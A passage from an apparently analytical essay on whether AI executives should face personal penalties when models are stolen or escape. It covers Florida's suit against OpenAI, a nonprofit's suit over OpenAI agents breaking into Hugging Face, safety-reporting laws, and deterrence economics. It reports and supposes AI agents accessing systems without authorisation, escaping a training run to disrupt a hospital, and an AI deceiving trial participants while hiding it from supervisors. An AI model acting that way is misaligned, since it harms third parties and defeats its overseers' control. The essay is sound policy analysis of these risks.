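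To make Altman personally liable, the state has to connect him to particular decisions. Its most specific allegation concerns OpenAI's 2024 release of GPT-4o. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to a day before Google's and cut months of safety testing to a week, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who asked for more time. The state also alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and wrongly told the board in 2022 that a safety panel had approved certain features of GPT-4. It further alleges that in 2023 he told OpenAI's president that the company's lawyers had said a new model did not need a safety review. When asked, the general counsel was "confused where sam got that impression".

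If the state can prove the GPT-4o allegation, it will have shown the kind of personal decision that tort law requires. So far it has relied heavily on press reports, including a *New Yorker* article, and it names no witness to the overruling. It will need testimony or internal messages, and OpenAI will probably say that a week was enough. The broader allegation that Altman controlled the company is weaker, because chief executives generally do. The counts of strict liability for a defective product also look doubtful against him, since the company makes and sells ChatGPT.

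Florida's trade practices law allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each "willful" violation. A violation is willful if the defendant "knew or should have known" that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. This standard is close to negligence, which makes fault easier for the state to prove. If a court counted one violation for each misled user, the penalty for a thousand users could reach $10 million. The state is also seeking damages, including punitive damages.

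Uthmeier added the summer's escapes to his case on 28 September, when he asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Altman. Among other things, he wants the court to stop them from developing any AI models without independent safeguards and approval, and from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* lists the evidence, which includes the Hugging Face break-in and an OpenAI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. The motion also quotes Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, as saying that he saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. It quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI should not train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control.

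These statements would help prove that OpenAI's leaders knew of the danger. They are less helpful in showing that Florida's consumer law is the right remedy. The law covers trade and commerce, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking an internal test, and nobody in Florida had bought them. The injunction provision that Uthmeier relies on is also "effective throughout the state". OpenAI does its research mainly in California, and as Tom's Hardware points out, it is doubtful that a Florida injunction could control model development outside the state.

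The injunction could matter more for Altman than the money. If a court orders a person by name to do something and he disobeys, the judge can fine or jail him for contempt. If Altman defied an order not to train models without outside approval, he could therefore be jailed without any new criminal statute. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Uthmeier filed the motion. Its spokesman said the company would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.

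The main ruling so far is about which court should hear the case. OpenAI tried to move it to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court in September. *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026) reports her findings that Florida's use of a federal children's privacy law to support its own consumer claims did not give her jurisdiction, and that federal law had not displaced those claims. The ruling is a procedural victory for Florida and does not settle whether Altman is liable. The request for an injunction still appeared to be pending in early November, when Dickinson Wright described it.

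The suit arose from a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 and came after prosecutors read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. Survivors and victims' families have brought their own suits in federal court. In November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Florida Attorney General Uthmeier had also announced a criminal investigation shortly before suing. In September he called for a new law with criminal penalties for corporations whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, WLRN reported, which suggests he may doubt that existing criminal law covers the conduct.

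### The defence that the AI did it

On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco over the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's position that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST did not sue Altman or anyone else who works at OpenAI.

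LASST claims that OpenAI violated California's hacking law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer "or causes" someone or something to access it. The wording on causing access fits an AI developer better than the federal Act does, because a company that sets agents running may cause what they do. But LASST still has to prove that OpenAI knowingly caused the access. It alleges that OpenAI switched off its cyber safeguards for the test and then failed to supervise the agents closely, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. If true, this is good evidence of carelessness, but OpenAI acted knowingly only if someone there realised where the agents were going.

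LASST also has to explain why it may sue, since the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers and Hugging Face has not joined the suit. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, and says that it diverted staff and money from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident. A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling gives that argument some support. The court held that an organisation can sue under that law if it spent resources responding to an unfair practice, as long as it did not spend them on the lawsuit itself. Private claimants cannot collect damages under the law, so LASST is asking for an order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and make the company change how it develops them, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

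LASST cites a California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, to counter the expected defense that the agents acted on their own. The statute bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Similarly, Dickinson Wright notes that an influential summary of American agency law treats a computer program as the instrument of the person using it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal also rejected Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot for bad advice to a passenger.

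AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but the claimant still has to prove her case. The defendant can argue that he did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the claimant was partly to blame. If a claim requires knowledge, proving carelessness is still not enough. In Case B, the statute would help the patients by stopping the company from blaming its AI agents. It would do little against the chief executive, because he would argue that he had nothing to do with the harm rather than that the AI acted on its own.

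### Laws written for the largest developers

Some newer laws deal directly with the theft or escape of a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law aimed at the companies that build the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. California requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. These include unauthorised access to a model's weights, unauthorised copying of them, and loss of control of a model, if the incident results in death or bodily injury. An escape that injures nobody can still count if the model deceived its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

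Under these definitions, the theft in Case A would not be reportable until someone had used the stolen model to injure a person, by which time a report would be of little use. Case B would be reportable only if a patient got worse while waiting for an operation.

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or follow a safety framework, failing to report an incident, or making false statements about risk. The framework must describe how the company protects its unreleased weights. If the company in Case A had promised in its framework to make the upgrade that its chief executive postponed, the state could fine it for breaking that promise, even though the theft itself was not a reportable incident. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

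New York's legislature originally passed a tougher bill in 2025. It covered the theft or escape of a model's weights, even without any injury, if the event showed an increased risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once the law takes effect in January 2027.

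The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models against cyberattack and to report serious incidents. It defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act covers theft more explicitly, giving companies five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. The European Commission can fine a maker that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

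The fines in California, New York and the EU all apply to the developer. An individual would have to pay only if they were the developer, and few individuals can afford to train a model that large.

SB 53's rules on internal reporting could still create legal trouble for executives. Large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously within the company and must share those reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, though a report accusing an officer or director need not go to that person. An executive who receives a report that the weights are poorly guarded cannot easily claim later that nobody told him. The statute does not punish him for ignoring the report, but someone suing him for negligence, or a prosecutor trying to prove recklessness under another law, could use it as evidence.

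### Personal penalties in China and Italy

China already fines individuals for security failures. Under its amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, if a company neglects its duty to protect the networks it operates and the results are serious, the authorities can fine both the company and the people directly responsible, including managers. For a large data leak, a responsible person can be fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. In the worst cases, such as when critical infrastructure loses its main functions, the maximum is 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for a person and 10 million yuan for the company.

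These penalties are not specific to AI, although the amendments also added an article on AI policy. The theft in Case A could fall under them if the authorities treated stolen weights as leaked data. Case B fits less well, because the duty is to protect one's own network and the agents attacked somebody else's. The people "directly responsible" may also be a security manager and an engineer. In Case A that would be perverse, since the head of security asked for the upgrade.

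Italy has gone further in principle. Law 132 of 2025 required the government to create one or more crimes of failing to adopt or update security measures when producing AI systems, putting them into circulation or using them professionally. A prosecutor would have to prove that the failure created a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state, but not that anyone was hurt. Either intent or negligence would be enough.

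Unlike most of the laws above, this one fits Case A well. The chief executive left out a security measure, and a foreign intelligence service with a copy of a powerful model might well be a concrete danger to the state. Whether the court could convict him, rather than a subordinate, would depend on the details of the decree. The law requires the government to consider how much control a person actually had over the system, which should help a junior engineer more than a chief executive who held the budget. It gave the government a year from October 2025 to write the decree, and nobody can commit the offence until the decree is in force.

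### Who decides whom to charge

Broad laws give prosecutors considerable discretion over whom to charge. In an opinion piece for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Les Leopold worries that prosecutors will spare AI executives. He argues that thousands of officials and politicians have money in AI companies, and that many people fear a fall in AI shares would bring down the economy. He wants a test case under the federal hacking Act, and thinks one serious prosecution could change the industry's behaviour almost immediately.

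Leopold gives no example of a prosecutor who dropped a case for these reasons, and the requirement of intent is enough to explain why federal prosecutors might not bring charges. But Leopold's suspicion would be hard to dismiss if a chief executive let his AI agents carry on after learning that they were inside a hospital's systems. The decision to charge him would fall to an administration that favours light regulation of the industry and has just signed a voluntary accord with its leaders.

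In Florida, the worry is that the attorney general's case is politically motivated. The state has taken on technology companies in defiance of President Trump, and AI has featured prominently in this year's race for governor, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. In his motion, Attorney General Uthmeier tells OpenAI that he is "answering your cry for help", which is unusual language for a court filing. The motion would halt only OpenAI's work, although Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own. But Florida has also sued the messaging platform Discord and asked a court for an order against Meta, which suggests a campaign against the whole industry more than a grudge against Altman. Even if Uthmeier has political motives, his case could still be sound.

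Such motives matter more when a law is vague. Florida's ban on "unconscionable" practices could cover many things that technology companies do, so enforcement depends heavily on whom the attorney general dislikes. California's requirement to report incidents within 15 days leaves its attorney general less discretion, because once a reportable incident has occurred, the only question is whether the company reported it in time.

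## The argument that fining the company is not enough

The new laws on lost models mostly fine the developer. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* argues for making executives personally liable as well, because lawsuits take years and are likely to end in fines that are "inconsequential to these companies". A legislature could answer that complaint simply by making the fines much larger. Economists have a more ambitious argument, developed with chemical explosions and oil spills in mind, that no fine on the company can be large enough for the worst accidents.

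The argument is that people are more careful when they could lose something by being careless. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so it will take too little care over harm that exceeds its assets. Its leaders also have interests of their own, and the company cannot punish them severely enough to change what they do, but the state can because it can imprison them.

### Do penalties make people careful?

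The economist Gary Becker set out the basic theory of deterrence in his 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*. Someone tempted to break a rule compares what he would gain with the penalty multiplied by the chance of being punished. If parking illegally saves a driver $15 and carries a one-in-ten chance of a $100 ticket, he parks illegally, because the expected fine is only $10. The city can stop him by doubling the fine or by hiring enough wardens to catch him twice as often. Doubling the fine is cheaper, so the theory tends to favour harsh penalties that few offenders suffer. But criminologists mostly find that the chance of getting caught deters offenders more than the length of the sentence.

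The threat of a large loss to the company may not do much to change how AI executives behave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks they would not, because they are racing for a market they believe is enormous and their young industry is prone to overconfidence.

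But Trout is asking about the company's money. An executive who would ignore a fine on his company might still fear prison. The race also makes a legal penalty more useful in one way, because a company that delays a launch to fix its sandboxes loses much less ground if the law makes its rivals do the same. This applies only to rivals the law can reach.

The next steps come from mathematical models, and the economists who built them did not test them against accident records.

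### A company can lose only what it has

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed defendants who cannot pay the damages they owe. A man with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment than a $30,000 one, since he loses everything either way. Shavell also describes an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely.

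A safeguard can be worth far more to society than to the company that pays for it. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control of a system in a way that does $10 trillion of harm. A safeguard costing $20 billion a year would halve that chance. On average it would prevent $50 billion of harm a year (half of 1 per cent of $10 trillion), so society would be $30 billion better off. But the company can lose only its $1 trillion, so the safeguard would save it an average of just $5 billion a year, and it declines to spend the $20 billion. Raising the fine to $10 trillion would change nothing, because a much smaller fine would already bankrupt the company.

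Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care pays nothing. If courts applied such a rule perfectly, the safeguard would free the company from the whole 1 per cent risk of ruin, which is worth $10 billion a year, still only half of what the safeguard costs.

Trout doubts that any of this is the industry's main problem. He took $20 billion as roughly the most that insurers would cover for one company, and asked which AI developers could pay it. He found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, many startups could not, and the answer for OpenAI and Anthropic depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Both companies have grown a great deal since he wrote this in 2025.

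So a fine on a large developer would probably be enough for harm on that scale. But the harm in the example is 500 times greater, and Trout estimates that all American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. Anyone who thinks AI could never do trillions of dollars of damage has little reason to accept this part of the argument.

Personal penalties are only one of the remedies when fining the company is not enough. Shavell also considers making companies buy insurance, which works well if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and charge accordingly. If the insurer can't, the customer has even less reason to be careful, since somebody else will pay. Companies could also be required to hold a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that such rules can shut out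 companies merely for being poor. Direct regulation of safety depends on the regulator knowing which safeguards work. Criminal punishment comes last on Shavell's 1986 list, and he warns that it is expensive for society.

A fine big enough to destroy the company could discourage it from monitoring its own people for misconduct. The legal scholars Hamdani and Klement make this argument about harsh penalties for professional firms, and give the accounting firm Arthur Andersen as an example of one ruined by a conviction.

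### When leaders and shareholders want different things

Individuals make a company's decisions, and they may well have left by the time of an accident. Trout quotes John Downer, who studies catastrophic technologies and observes that managers hold their posts for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter. For example, a chief executive who launches a system on time could get a bonus this year, while a successor would have to deal with a disaster nine years from now.

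This step is weaker than it looks, because the shareholders in the example do not want the safeguard either. A chief executive who served them faithfully would leave it out, though one who followed his conscience instead might put it in. The gap between his interests and theirs matters only once the law has given the shareholders a reason to want the company to be safe.

Founders with large shareholdings make this plain. If the founder owns a tenth of the trillion-dollar company, his share of the safeguard's cost is $2 billion a year. It protects his shares from becoming worthless, but that is worth only $500 million a year to him on average, so he is $1.5 billion better off without it. His interests match the other shareholders' almost perfectly, and he still makes the choice that is worse for everybody else. (Whether bankers' own shareholdings made them careful before the crash of 2008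 is a matter of dispute.)

### Leaders whom the company cannot punish

Even if the law makes a company want to be safe, its employees may still be careless. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, explain why, using the example of an employee who could cause a $500,000 accident. Taking care would cost him $2,000 worth of effort and cut the chance of an accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. That would prevent $15,000 of harm on average, so he should take care.

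His employer can at most withhold his pay of about $32,000. Carelessness raises his chance of losing it by three percentage points, an average loss of a little under $1,000, but saves him effort worth $2,000, so he is careless. If the state can also take $100,000 from him after an accident, the average loss from carelessness rises to about $4,000, and he takes care.

Polinsky and Shavell think the state can collect more than an employer can because it can jail people who don't pay. A person facing jail will hand over money he hid from creditors, or borrow from relatives.

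The employer has to pay the employee a little more to accept the risk of a fine, but it gains overall because accidents become rarer. In the example, its costs fall from $50,000 to $38,000 per unit. They fall by another $1,000 if the court deducts the employee's fine from the company's damages, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend, so that nobody pays twice for the same harm. On this reasoning, shareholders should welcome personal penalties for their managers. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman had already argued in 1984 for supplementing penalties on the company with managers' liability where the company penalties fail.

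A chief executive has much more to lose than the employee in this example. His board can pay him in shares that he cannot sell for ten years, and take them back if something goes wrong. If the company stood to lose tens of billions of dollars from a careless launch, it could easily offer him more for waiting than he would gain by going ahead.

This works only if the board is in charge, and a board that can't dismiss its chief executive will also find it hard to cut his pay. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in November 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit unless the directors resigned, as Trout notes in a footnote. Altman returned within days.

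### What prison adds

Fines on individuals, like fines on companies, are limited by what the offender owns. An executive with $50 million can lose only $50 million, however much harm he has done. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), in *Structure of Penalties*, treat prison as a second-best solution when a person's wealth is too small for a fine to have enough effect. Becker also preferred fines when offenders could pay them, because a fine only moves money from one person to another, whereas prison uses up money and years of the offender's life.

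Prison also deters the very rich. A founder with $100 billion would hardly notice a $50 million fine, but no amount of money would give him back five years spent in prison.

None of this applies to the company itself, because a company cannot be imprisoned. Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks, therefore concludes that a civil court could match any penalty that criminal law imposes on a corporation, though criminal law gives the authorities better procedures.

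Polinsky and Shavell would send an employee to prison only if he was negligent, not whenever there was an accident. An executive who knows that taking care will keep him out of prison has a strong reason to be careful, and if the courts made no mistakes, nobody would have to go to prison. The company should pay for the harm even if everyone was careful, so that the price of its product reflects the danger.

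Courts make mistakes, and prosecutors have to find the right defendant. Coffee (2022), a specialist in corporate crime, agrees that the threat of punishment can deter executives but warns that senior executives are much harder to identify and prosecute. He wants to keep punishing companies too, because that gives them a reason to report wrongdoing and hand over the people responsible. A prosecutor in Case B, where agents leave a training run and disrupt a hospital, would need that help to find out who made which decisions.

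The opacity of AI systems may be a smaller obstacle. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the software. This inference is more useful in a claim against the carmaker than in one against its chief executive, because running a red light is not evidence of who approved the car.

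### The executive's sums

The chance of conviction matters a lot because the worst losses are rare. Suppose the trillion-dollar company's salaried chief executive would gain $20 million in bonuses and share options by skipping the safeguard. After a loss that the law punishes, there would be a 20 per cent chance that a court would convict him.

If the law punishes only catastrophes, even a severe sentence has little effect. Suppose an executive would lose $20 million by adopting a safeguard, and would dread the sentence as much as losing $5 billion. The safeguard makes a catastrophe only half a percentage point less likely, and if one occurred, he would have a one-in-five chance of being convicted. On average, the safeguard's protection is worth $5 million to him, so he skips it and keeps the $20 million.

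Near misses are much more common. Suppose the company has a 30 per cent chance of one each year, and the safeguard would cut this to 10 per cent. If the law punishes near misses with a sentence that the company's leader would pay $1 billion to avoid, the safeguard spares him $40 million on average, so he installs it.

| What the law punishes | Fall in the yearly chance of a loss | Chance of conviction after a loss | How he values the sentence | Expected cost that the safeguard spares him |
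|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes only | 0.5 percentage points | 20% | $5 billion | $5 million |
| Near misses | 20 percentage points | 20% | $1 billion | $40 million |

The sentence for a near miss is only a fifth as severe as the sentence for a catastrophe, but the safeguard prevents forty times as many near misses as catastrophes. To get the same result by punishing catastrophes alone, the law would need a sentence the leader considered as bad as losing more than $20 billion, or an 80 per cent chance of convicting him.

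These sums are for an executive who knows the probabilities, cares only about himself, and treats a small chance of a long sentence as equal to its average cost. He is also assumed to be as likely to be convicted with the safeguard as without it, which would be unjust. If courts always acquitted executives who had installed the safeguard, installing it would remove his entire risk of prison. That would be worth $10 million to him if the law punished only catastrophes, which is still too little, and $60 million if it punished near misses.

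The figures for near misses are the weakest part. If the safeguard cut the chance only from 30 to 25 per cent, it would save him $10 million under the original assumptions, and he would skip it.

The $20 million figure also matters. The founder who owns a tenth of the company saves $1.5 billion a year by skipping the safeguard, so a threat worth $40 million would not persuade him to install it. He would install it only if he dreaded the sentence more than losing about $37 billion. Some very rich people might, but that is a lot of dread to expect from a sentence for a near miss.

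### When the threat is empty

A catastrophe might also destroy the courts or kill the executive. Nobody could then impose the sentence he valued at $5 billion, so the threat of it would not deter him. The law has to act earlier, by punishing near misses or breaches of safety rules.

Some executives do not believe in the danger. One who thinks his engineers exaggerate every risk tenfold will value the threat of prison for a near miss at $4 million instead of $40 million, and will skip the safeguard. Near misses have become hard to dismiss since the summer of 2026, but an executive can still believe they will happen to someone else. Trout lists the "winner's curse" among the industry's biases. Here it means roughly that when several companies estimate the danger of a new system, the first to go ahead is likely to be the one that underestimated it most.

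Other leaders keep developing AI even though they believe it is dangerous. Trout records that in 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, and that Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". A person who believes this already expects to lose everything if it happens, so the threat of prison for the same event adds no deterrent. He may continue because he thinks someone less careful would otherwise build the technology first. A penalty for near misses could still influence him, because he would expect to survive one and serve the sentence.

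### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, starts from the same problem but proposes a remedy that doesn't involve prison. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he proposes making developers strictly liable and letting courts award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses, when a system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe.

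In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, this would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

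American law does not currently allow this. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards many times the actual loss. Weil's are 200 times the loss. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his longer article, adds that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on a disaster that did not happen, and that legislation is a more likely route than the courts.

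A jury would also struggle to tell a 0.2 per cent risk from a 0.02 per cent one, though the lower figure would cut the award by nine-tenths. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same guess, and make it earlier, before a particular system has failed in a particular way. This is true, but a regulator who guesses wrong can revise the rule the next year, while a jury's award may be worth billions.

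The invented company would profit from the safeguard only if damages exceeded $75 billion for each near miss. At $75 billion, the safeguard would save the company $15 billion a year in damages, because it makes a near miss 20 percentage points less likely. Together with the $5 billion the safeguard already saved, that would let the company break even. If only one near miss in five led to an award, the figure would rise to $375 billion, since Polinsky and Shavell's rule is to divide the damages by the chance of having to pay them. The company could pay even that without going bankrupt. Its board would also have a strong reason to offer the chief executive more than the $20 million he would gain by skipping the safeguard. If the board is in charge, Weil's remedy would therefore achieve much of what a personal penalty would.

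The main weakness of relying on lawsuits is that somebody has to sue. In Case B, the patients whose operations were postponed might do so. In Case A, where a foreign intelligence service copies the weights, there may be nobody who can. Hugging Face could have sued but chose not to. A prosecutor can bring a case even when no victim is willing to. Weil also accepts that AI companies may be unable to keep out hackers who work for a government, and suggests regulation and direct government help with security. If he is right, no penalty would have stopped the theft in Case A, though the threat of one might still have got the upgrade installed.

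Companies might also learn to prevent small incidents without preventing large ones. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer might seal off the shared package store but leave unchanged the training that had rewarded agents for probing systems. Weil acknowledges this problem in his summary, and would award punitive damages only to the extent that precautions against the small harm would also have made a catastrophe less likely. A criminal penalty for near misses would need a similar limit. Otherwise, executives would have an incentive to fix only the problems prosecutors happened to notice, or to hide problems from them.

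Strict liability for companies has an advantage over a negligence rule. *We should push for no fault liability*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, points out that under negligence, evidence a company gathers about the risks of its systems might be used against it. Under strict liability, the company has to pay either way, so it has less reason to avoid gathering that evidence.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) adopts strict liability but does not propose charging for near misses. Its model bill would apply only after a frontier system had killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face break-in would probably fall far short of these thresholds. The bill would therefore help victims of a disaster whose damages the developer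 could afford, but it would not make the developer pay for the larger risks it had taken.

Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability in civil cases but thinks that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns what the company did. This is a reason to prosecute that does not depend on deterrence, but it is also a reason to be sure that the defendant deserves that condemnation.

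### Too much caution

A personal penalty can make an executive too careful, because he spends the company's money to protect himself. The chief executive in the example gives up $20 million by installing a safeguard that costs his shareholders $20 billion. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Halving it would then prevent only $5 billion of harm a year, so the safeguard would be a waste of money. But he would still install it if near misses were as common as before and carried the same sentence. Weil's damages are less prone to this, at least in theory, because they shrink with the risk of catastrophe, unlike a fixed prison term for any escape.

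Court errors make this worse. Polinsky and Shavell warn that people who fear being wrongly found negligent may take excessive care or avoid worthwhile activities, especially if they dislike risk. An executive could cancel a project that might have found new medicines, fearing that one of its AI agents might escape and that a jury might not understand the sandbox built to contain it. For much the same reason, Slabe opposes strict criminal liability even for companies, arguing that it would convict careful developers along with negligent ones and discourage work that society wants.

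Weil replies that strict civil liability, if courts apply it properly, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. He concedes that a developer does not capture all the benefits of its work, and proposes making up the difference with grants, tax credits and prizes. This is a good answer for a company, which can use subsidies to offset its damages, but not for an executive facing prison, because a tax credit for his employer does not shorten his sentence. The company could pay him more to take the risk, as Polinsky and Shavell expect, but the higher pay might attract the people who worry least about prison.

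One way to protect the benefits is to cap what a developer can owe. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes strict but limited liability for AI catastrophes, like that for nuclear power, partly to keep insurance premiums affordable. Weil objects that engineers know how to run a nuclear plant safely but not how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. His objection seems right if the aim is deterrence. A company whose liability is capped has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond the cap, which is the problem Shavell described.

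Developers might also go elsewhere. Within the United States, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, argues against the federal moratorium on state AI rules that Frazier favours. A size threshold would address much of the concern about small companies. The Future of Life Institute's bill, for example, covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

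Weil admits that liability alone cannot stop companies from moving to more lenient countries. He suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly America and China, would enforce each other's civil judgments, but doubts that it is practical. Personal penalties are somewhat harder to escape than damages. A company can set up a subsidiary abroad in a few weeks, but an executive avoiding a penalty has to leave home and stay out of any country that might send him back. But the founders of a new company could start it in a more lenient country.

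Few developers would leave California to avoid locking down a package store or paying someone to read the alarms at night. A safeguard that cost $20 billion a year would give them a much stronger reason to leave. Even if nobody moved, foreign rivals could gain ground, as Hawley's Republican colleagues fear. The world would be no safer if those rivals were less careful than the companies they overtook.

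## What the offence punishes: the loss, the harm or the danger

A criminal law on lost AI systems could punish an executive for any of three things. A loss offence would punish him for carelessly letting the system escape or be stolen, whether or not harm followed. A harm offence would apply only if the loss caused death, injury or serious damage. An endangerment offence would punish him for safeguards so poor that they created a serious risk, even if the company never lost anything.

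Suppose two farmers each leave a shotgun in an unlocked porch. A burglar happens to steal one of the guns and shoots a shopkeeper with it. Under an endangerment offence, both farmers are guilty even before the burglar arrives. Under a loss offence, only the farmer whose gun was stolen is guilty, and he would be guilty even if the burglar had thrown the gun into a lake. Under a harm offence, that farmer's guilt depends on the shopkeeper's injuries.

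| Offence | What the prosecutor must prove, besides fault | What is left to luck |
|---|---|---|
| Endangerment | The safeguards were poor enough to create a serious risk | Whether anybody finds out |
| Loss | A theft or escape happened, and the defendant's carelessness allowed it | Whether a thief tries, or an agent finds the gap |
| Harm | All of that, and the loss led to death, injury or damage | What the thief or the agent does next |

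### Losing military secrets

America already has an offence for losing defence secrets. Section 793(f) of the federal criminal code covers anyone entrusted with information "relating to the national defense" who through gross negligence permits it to be "lost, stolen, abstracted, or destroyed", as reproduced in VictimLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 793* (2018). The maximum sentence is ten years, according to LSU Law's *Espionage Act*. The material must have been compromised, according to case notes in an annotated code published by the CIA. But the prosecutor need not show that an enemy used the secrets or that anyone was harmed.

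Civilian prosecutors have hardly ever used it. James Comey, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2016 that the Justice Department had brought one such case in 99 years. The defendant was apparently James Smith, an FBI agent accused of letting an informant copy secret papers from his briefcase. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement instead. Comey was explaining why he had not recommended charges over Hillary Clinton's private email server, and he said that prosecutors had long had doubts about jailing people for carelessness. Some members of Congress still wanted a stricter law. A bill from that period, summarised by LegiList, would have removed the requirement of gross negligence and made the offence one of strict liability, but it did not pass.

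Section 793(f) probably does not cover the weights of an ordinary commercial model, though it might cover a model trained on classified data for the armed forces. If Congress wrote an equivalent for weights, the chief executive in Case A, who postponed a security upgrade despite a written warning, would be an obvious target. His best defence would be that such thieves would have got in even with the upgrade. The loss would have to happen *through* his gross negligence, so the prosecutor might have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the upgrade would have kept them out. Congress could help the prosecutor by requiring only that the missing safeguard made the theft substantially easier.

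In Case B, where agents leave a training run and disrupt a hospital, the prosecutor would not have to prove any harm to patients under an equivalent offence for escapes. She would still have to prove that the chief executive himself was grossly negligent. That he had heard of no alarm would not be a complete defence, because a reasonable person running hacking tests on that scale would have made sure that somebody was watching and could stop them.

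### The caesium at Goiânia

Brazilian courts have dealt with a much deadlier theft from careless owners. In December 1985 a radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia moved to new premises. It took its cobalt machine but left behind one containing caesium-137, a highly radioactive substance, without telling the national nuclear commission. On 13 September 1987 two scavengers found the machine in the old building, which by then had no roof, doors or windows, and took part of it away in a wheelbarrow. The caesium ended up with a scrap dealer, who was fascinated by its blue glow and shared it with relatives and neighbours. Four people died, including his six-year-old niece, who had eaten some of the caesium with her food (Evangelista, *Acidente radiológico, césio-137*, 2013).

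The trial judgment, the Justiça Federal's *Sentença nº 720/92* (1992), convicted the clinic's three owners, all doctors, and its physicist of negligent homicide and negligent injury. The owners said that they had been short of money and that guards had watched the building. The judge replied that lack of money did not excuse 21 months of neglect, and that any guards would have stopped the two men who came with a wheelbarrow. The physicist had gone back in June 1987 to take parts for the cobalt machine, found the doors missing and done nothing about the caesium.

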